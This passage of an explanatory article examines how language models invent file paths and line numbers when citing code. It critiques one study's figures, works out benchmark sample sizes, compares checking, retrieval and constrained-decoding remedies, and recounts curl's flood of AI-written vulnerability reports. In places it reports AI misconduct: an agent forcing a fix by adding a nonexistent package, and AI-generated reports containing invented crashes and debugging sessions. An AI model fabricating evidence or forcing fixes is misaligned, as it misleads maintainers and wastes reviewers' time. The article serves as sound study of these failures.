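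Arafat attributes the misplaced ranges to outdated training data. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, has a knowledge cutoff of April 2023. Werkzeug was still at version 2.3.6 in June of that year, so version 3.0.0, the one in the test, came out after the cutoff. If ChatGPT was using GPT-4 Turbo, its training data didn't include version 3.0.0, and some of its line numbers may have been correct for an earlier release. But Arafat doesn't report comparing them with earlier versions, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

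### Discrepancies in the paper

Several other numbers in the paper contradict each other. Arafat describes a collection of 30 repositories with 29,900 Python files, divided into 69,280 pieces of code, but the figures for the individual repositories add up to 39,936 files and 106,789 pieces. The text also gives a total of about 577,000 lines, which would average only 19 lines per file.

Flask has 850 Python files in the table of repositories and 892 in the section on the 30 questions. The second number may be a copying error, because the table gives 892 for FastAPI. Both are far too high for Flask, judging by the counts that Yanuganti and colleagues published two months earlier:

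| Project | Python files (Arafat) | Python files (Yanuganti) | Files of all kinds (Yanuganti) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 850 or 892 | 94 | 200 |
| Click | 234 | 61 | 167 |
| FastAPI | 892 | 1,016 | 2,515 |
| PyTorch | 4,123 | 3,940 | 19,385 |

The two studies may have used different versions or excluded different files. That could explain the gaps for FastAPI and PyTorch, but it can't easily explain why Arafat counted more Python files in Flask and Click than Yanuganti and colleagues counted in total.

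The count for Werkzeug is just as doubtful. Arafat gives 1,245 Python files for version 3.0.0. Arch Linux's *python-werkzeug 3.1.8-1 File List* shows only 168 installed files for a later version, including compiled copies. An installed library usually leaves out tests and examples, so the repository has more. But Debian counts 21,938 lines of Python in the full source package of version 3.1.3. That would average fewer than 18 lines per file across 1,245 files, whereas the `match` method alone takes up 173 lines according to Arafat's own line numbers.

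Errors in these totals don't directly affect GPT-4's score. Mistakes about code locations are more serious, since the closed-book test depends on knowing the right ones. In one worked example, Arafat puts the class `MethodNotAllowed` on lines 345–378 of `werkzeug/exceptions.py`, and shortly afterwards on lines 67–89. A class has only one location in a given version. If the first range is right, the second starts 278 lines too early, which is a larger error than those Arafat reports for GPT-4.

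Another example describes a search that returned `werkzeug/routing/utils.py`, with the function `append_slash_redirect`. That function is in `werkzeug/utils.py`, one directory higher, and the routing directory has no `utils.py`. The June 2023 listing *Coverage for … `werkzeug/routing/__init__.py`* shows no import from a module of that name. A search system can return only files it has indexed, so the example can't be an accurate record of a search through the real library. By the test for nonexistent paths, `werkzeug/routing/utils.py` is invented, like GPT-4's `validator.py`.

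Some of the statistics don't match the paper's tables either. Arafat reports a correlation of −0.72 between how often six open models cited code in the right format and how often they hallucinated, but the six pairs of percentages in the table give −0.995. Arafat may have calculated the published figure from individual responses, but describes it as a comparison across the six models. The paper also contains a stray sentence about choosing "two PostgreSQL operators", although the study is about Python libraries.

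The paper doesn't list the 30 questions or print GPT-4's answers to them, so a reader can't use it to check the count of 14. Arafat links to a code repository and promises to release the evaluation data once a conference or journal accepts the paper.

The test is too small and the paper too unreliable for 45 per cent to serve as a general error rate, even for models from 2023. The figure gives no useful estimate for the models people use in 2026. The count of 14 may still be correct, since GPT-4 could easily have made such errors, and `validator.py` is a believable example of one.

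### How many questions a test needs

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether one model gives fewer bad answers than another. The usual standard is a 5 per cent significance level, at which two equally good models would seem to differ in one test out of 20, and a power of 80 per cent, which means that the test detects a real difference four times out of five. If the models' true error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each model has to answer about

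$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions. To distinguish 45 per cent from 30 per cent, that is 160 questions per model. Smaller differences need many more:

| Error rates to distinguish (%) | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 45 and 15 | 33 |
| 45 and 30 | 160 |
| 45 and 35 | about 370 |
| 45 and 40 | about 1,530 |

With only 30 questions per model, the test would reliably detect a difference only if the better model's error rate were about 14 per cent or lower.

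The formula assumes the two models answer separate sets of questions. If they answer the same ones, the researcher can ignore the questions that both get right or both get wrong and compare the rest. Suppose only the weaker model is wrong on 20 per cent of the questions, and only the stronger one is wrong on 5 per cent. The difference is still 15 points, but about 85 questions are enough to detect it.

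Asking several questions about the same file increases the number of questions needed, because a model that can't recall the file may get them all wrong. If there are $m$ questions per file and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the required number grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five questions per file and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the 160 questions become 288. Asking one question about each of many files is more efficient. Asking the same question ten times shows how consistent a model is, but it isn't a substitute for asking ten different ones.

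### What a new test could look like

No newer study seems to have measured invented paths and wrong line numbers together in answers given from memory. Fattha and colleagues counted nonexistent paths from two Claude models in 2026, but the models had to name every file in a bug fix and gave no line numbers. The Decoder reports that agents in SWE-Explore usually found the right file but missed the relevant lines. Because those agents could open the code, their errors show how hard it is to select relevant lines and don't measure how well a model remembers line numbers.

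Researchers have built much larger tests in other fields. *LegalCiteBench* contains about 24,000 items, some of which ask models to supply legal citations from memory. Lawyers, like programmers, need references that other people can look up, so an invented case is useless to them however plausible it sounds. A test of code citations could be just as large with little manual work, since a script can find the right locations and score most of the answers.

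Such a test should cover current models and libraries that differ in popularity, for example Django, Werkzeug and a package that few people use. Without the little-used package, the test would probably underestimate how often models make errors on ordinary code. The researcher would also have to switch off web search and file access, and check the record of each answer to confirm that the model didn't use them.

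Each question should be asked about two releases, one from well before the model's cutoff and one from after it. A few months before the cutoff may not be enough, because the model's effective cutoff for a library can be much earlier. The most informative functions are those that moved between the two releases. If a model gives the old location for both, its memory is accurate but outdated. If it is wrong about both, the cause is probably something other than outdated memory, and searching the file's history can help confirm this. Functions that stayed in place serve as a comparison, because questions about the newer release may be harder even when nothing has moved.

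Four libraries with two releases each make eight groups of questions. To compare any two groups with the precision described above, a researcher would need about 160 questions in each, or 1,280 per model. These would require only about 640 functions, since each function can appear in a question about both releases. A smaller test could still estimate an overall rate, but a few questions per library wouldn't be enough to draw conclusions about individual libraries.

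Arafat's questions all asked for a file and a line range, so the results can't show whether the model made errors because it lacked knowledge or because the format required an answer. To measure how many errors come from forcing the model to guess, researchers could ask each question twice, once with a prompt that demands both the path and the lines, and once with a prompt that accepts "unknown" for either.

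The questions also have to be new to the model. Yanuganti and colleagues tested models on both new questions and questions from the models' training data. Their Click model named exactly the right files for 100 per cent of the questions it had trained on and 75 per cent of the new ones. For Jinja, the figures were 95 and 48 per cent, although there were only 27 new questions. If researchers publish a test, later models may train on it and score well without answering other questions about the libraries any more accurately.

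Researchers can still publish the questions and raw answers after each round, then generate new questions for the next models. They should include the scoring script and the exact commits with the answers. Others could then recount the errors, or see how much the error rate changes under a stricter or more lenient rule, such as accepting a cited range that starts within 10 lines of the function.

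## What changes when the model can look or its answer is checked

A developer can add software that checks a model's citations afterwards, shows the model the code before it answers, or stops it from writing names that don't exist. Each of these removes some errors and leaves others:

| Set-up | What it needs | Errors it removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer | The question | None | All six kinds |
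| Check after the answer | The files at one commit | Paths that don't exist there, ranges past the end | Wrong real files, misplaced ranges, missing files |
| Retrieval with an overlap check | A searchable copy of the repository | Citations of code that wasn't in the prompt | Irrelevant or incomplete code, wrong explanations |
| Restriction to valid names | A complete list of names | Invented names | Real names that are wrong |

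### Checking that the cited lines exist

The simplest check is a short script that runs after the model has answered. It needs the answer and a copy of the repository at the commit the user asked about. The script extracts each path and line range, looks for the path with and without `src/`, and counts the lines of the file. For Werkzeug's old routing module, two Git commands do most of the work:

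`git cat-file -e 2.1.2:src/werkzeug/routing.py`

`git show 2.1.2:src/werkzeug/routing.py | wc -l`

The `cat-file` command fails if version 2.1.2 has no such file, and the `show` command, combined with `wc -l`, prints the number of lines. Suppose a user asks where Werkzeug 2.1 matches a request to a URL rule, and the model gives one of these citations:

| Citation | Path exists | Range fits | What the reader finds |
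|---|---|---|---|
| `werkzeug/routing/validator.py`, 123–145 | No | – | No file |
| `werkzeug/routing.py`, 5000–5050 | Yes | No | No such lines |
| `werkzeug/routing.py`, 1777–1835 | Yes | Yes | `dispatch`, the wrong method |
| `werkzeug/routing.py`, 1859–2047 | Yes | Yes | `match`, the right method |

The script accepts the citation of `dispatch` because those lines exist. It doesn't use the user's question, so it can't detect that they are the wrong lines. A long file also makes the test easy to pass. A model that picked a random line from the first 2,047 would always pass, but it would pick one of the 189 lines in `match` only about 9 per cent of the time.

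Asking for the function's name as well allows a stricter check. Python's parser can find where `MapAdapter.match` is defined, and the software can compare that location with the cited range or replace the model's line numbers. Arafat suggests function-level citations because an edit that moves code by five or ten lines makes a line citation wrong but doesn't change the function's name. The model can still choose the wrong function. If it answered `MapAdapter.dispatch`, the software would supply accurate line numbers for the wrong method.

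When a citation fails the check, the software can delete it or ask the model to try again. Without file access, the model can only guess again, so repeated attempts will tend to end with a path that exists, whether or not it is the right one.

### Giving the model the code first

Arafat's system searches the repository before the model answers. It divides the code into functions, classes and methods, and records each one's line numbers. For each question, it combines a keyword search with a search by meaning, which compares numerical representations of the question and the code. It then follows import statements from the four best files to find related ones, and puts up to about 12,000 characters of code into the prompt. After the model answers, the system checks whether the lines the model cites overlap this code.

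In one example, the prompt contained lines 492–664 of `werkzeug/routing/map.py`, so the system accepted a citation of lines 498–512. It would also have accepted lines 1–500, because a citation only has to share one line with the code in the prompt.

Arafat tested the system with six open models of up to 13 billion parameters, on 180 questions each. The reported accuracy is 92 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for keyword search alone and 78 per cent for search by meaning alone. An answer counts as accurate if at least one of its citations is valid.

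The models didn't write all of the valid citations. When an answer had none, the system appended the location of the highest-ranked piece of code. It did this for 32 per cent of the answers counted as accurate, so only about 63 per cent of all answers had a valid citation from the model itself, though the paper's results for individual models imply about 76 per cent. An appended citation can't fail the overlap test, because the system copies it from the code it retrieved. Arafat estimates that the highest-ranked code was relevant 87 per cent of the time. If that also holds for the answers that needed an appended citation, about one in eight of those citations pointed to irrelevant code.

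The paper also claims "zero hallucinations", but its table gives hallucination rates from 2 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder to 19 per cent for Mistral. Perhaps the table counts what the models wrote, while the claim covers only answers that passed the check. If so, the claim is true almost by definition, because the check rejects any citation that doesn't overlap the supplied code. Arafat also reports that the check raised no false alarms, but then describes one among 32 flagged answers, in which the citation narrowly missed the retrieved code.

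These models still invented locations when they had code in the prompt. About a quarter of their answers broke the citation rules, and 16 per cent of those, or about 4 per cent of all answers, cited a place that didn't exist. The check can catch invented locations, but Arafat acknowledges that it can't detect when a model cites the right code but misunderstands it.

It also can't find code that the search missed. On questions that needed several files, following imports raised the share of complete citations from 58 to 82 per cent. Retrieval brought only a modest gain in Alebachew and colleagues' test on Java projects.

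Five developers who tried Arafat's system averaged 2.7 minutes per question, compared with 6.8 minutes using their usual tools. But they had already attempted the same questions with those tools, so some of the time saved may have come from practice.

### Allowing only names on a list

*PackMonitor* prevents a model from finishing an invented package name. When it detects the command `pip install` in the model's output, it sets the probability of a token in the package name to zero if that token can't lead to a name on its list of 706,618 names from PyPI. For example, a model may recommend `google-protobuf` because programmers import the library as `google.protobuf`, but it can't complete that name because the name isn't on the list.

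The researchers compared this with adding real package names to the prompt and with asking the model to check its own answer. The table shows the percentage of recommended packages that didn't exist, for three of the five models they tested.

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 8.39 | 3.25 | 5.71 |
| Real names added to the prompt | 5.77 | 3.33 | 5.15 |
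| Model checks its own answer | 7.55 | 1.95 | 4.22 |
| Restriction to the list | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The restriction made answers 7 to 28 per cent slower. Fine-tuning was less effective and did more damage. In a separate test, it lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.14 to 2.66 per cent, but the model's score on a standard programming benchmark fell by 26.9 percentage points. The restriction didn't change that score, which is unsurprising because it acts only after `pip install`.

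The zeros apply only to install commands in chat answers. A name on the list can still belong to the wrong package, or even a malicious one, since attackers' packages are on the list too.

The same method, applied to file paths, would replace some invented paths with real but wrong ones. In the earlier made-up example, a model gave `map` a probability of 40 per cent, `rules` 20 and `matcher` 10, and split the remaining 30 among names that don't exist. If each name were a single token, blocking the invented ones would raise `map` to 57 per cent, `rules` to 29 and `matcher` to 14. If `map.py` is the right answer, the model would be right more often, but it would cite a wrong real file 43 per cent of the time instead of 30, and a wrong real file is harder to notice than an invented one.

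The restriction would help very little with line numbers. Every number up to the file's length is valid, so the restriction would only prevent ranges past the end.

Software can also correct names after the model has written them. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns Python code into a syntax tree, a representation of the program's structure. The tool imports the libraries that the code uses and lists the functions they contain. If the code calls a function that isn't on the list, the tool looks for the real name with the most similar spelling.

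The software was tested on 200 short programs written by GPT-5, 161 of which contained errors chosen for the test. It detected 141 of these (87.6 per cent) and corrected 124 (77.0 per cent). It raised no false alarms, but only 39 of the programs were correct, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 7 per cent.

Some failed corrections produced a real function, but the wrong one. For example, the software changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` in a program that should have called `np.mean`. Spelling would be an even worse guide for file paths. Most errors in this test were misspellings or missing imports, but `validator.py` isn't a misspelling of any file in Werkzeug's routing directory. The closest names there are `matcher.py` and `__init__.py`, each seven edits away. `matcher.py` contains code that matches requests, but a spelling correction would find it only by luck.

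### Agents that can open the files

Coding agents can list directories and open files before they act, but don't always do so. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) mention an agent that tried to force a fix for a SWE-bench problem by adding a package that doesn't exist.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of mistake happens in 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work inside a repository. Of 120,801 actions, 9,595 (about 8 per cent) relied on something that wasn't true of the files or tools. Nearly 44 per cent of the runs contained at least one such action. Failed runs made up four fifths of the sample, which raises that figure, but it was still 32 per cent among successful runs. The runs came from an existing public collection, so current models may do better.

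About 43 per cent of the invalid actions involved files or directories, and 42 per cent involved Python modules or the names inside them. In one example, an agent's script tried to import `DVC` from the package `dvc`, which exists but doesn't contain that name. Other mistakes were unrelated to memory of the code. One agent tried to search lines 100–1200 of a file with a command that doesn't accept line numbers, so the tool looked for a file called `100`.

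Only 2 per cent of the invalid actions involved a line range or the file currently open. This figure may undercount wrong line numbers, because Shan and colleagues found candidates through error messages, and editing the wrong lines of a real file may not cause an error.

When an agent recovered from a mistake, it typically needed three more steps and about 22,400 tokens. In 30 per cent of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never successfully retried the action. To avoid this, they built software that checks each action just before it runs. In a test on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four agent programs, the software found 72 per cent of the invalid actions, and 94 per cent of its warnings were correct. Three language models doing the same check found only 45 to 54 per cent and took over 14 seconds per action, while the software took a few thousandths of a second.

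Most of the software's misses (288 of 390) happened because it could not work out which file or name the action needed. When warned, the agents corrected about 95 per cent of the invalid actions. Unlike a model answering from memory, an agent can search for the right path after a warning.

A model can find the right code and still produce a wrong fix. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 16,758 agent runs on programming problems. With two of the three agent programs, stronger models such as GPT-5 had edited the right functions in 60 to 69 per cent of their failures.

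### Reports about functions that don't exist

Unchecked answers do more harm when users send them to other people. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks. In 2019, the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the project had found 81 real problems this way and paid more than $90,000. But about 20 per cent of that year's reports were "AI slop", and only about 5 per cent had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. At two reports a week, that is about one real vulnerability every ten weeks.

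*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one such report, which blamed a function that doesn't exist and included an invented crash and debugging session. A text search would have shown that the function didn't exist, but a volunteer still had to read the report and check. It is unclear whether the model had access to curl's source, so it may not have been answering from memory.

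According to LWN, Stenberg tried to stop these reports by asking people to declare their use of AI, banning some and publicly shaming others, with limited success. He later estimated that 30 to 70 per cent of reports were AI slop, though the exact rate was hard to determine. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

The reports then improved within months. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to 15 or 16 per cent, while the number of reports had about doubled since 2025. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post that Willison (2026) quoted in *The pressure*. At that pace and April's confirmation rate, curl would confirm at least one vulnerability a week. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had been "practically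 gone" since spring, although people had used AI for all of the hundreds of recent reports.

Better tools are probably part of the reason. Reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Running it is a much stronger test than checking that a file exists, because it shows that the real code misbehaves. The end of the rewards may also have discouraged people who were only after the money. But that can't be the whole explanation, because developers from Django, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

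Accurate reports still take hours or days to assess, and AI tools often mistake ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes curl's main developers as overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has handled the less serious reports in public so that more people can help.

In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). The curl team confirmed five. Stenberg classes another 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.
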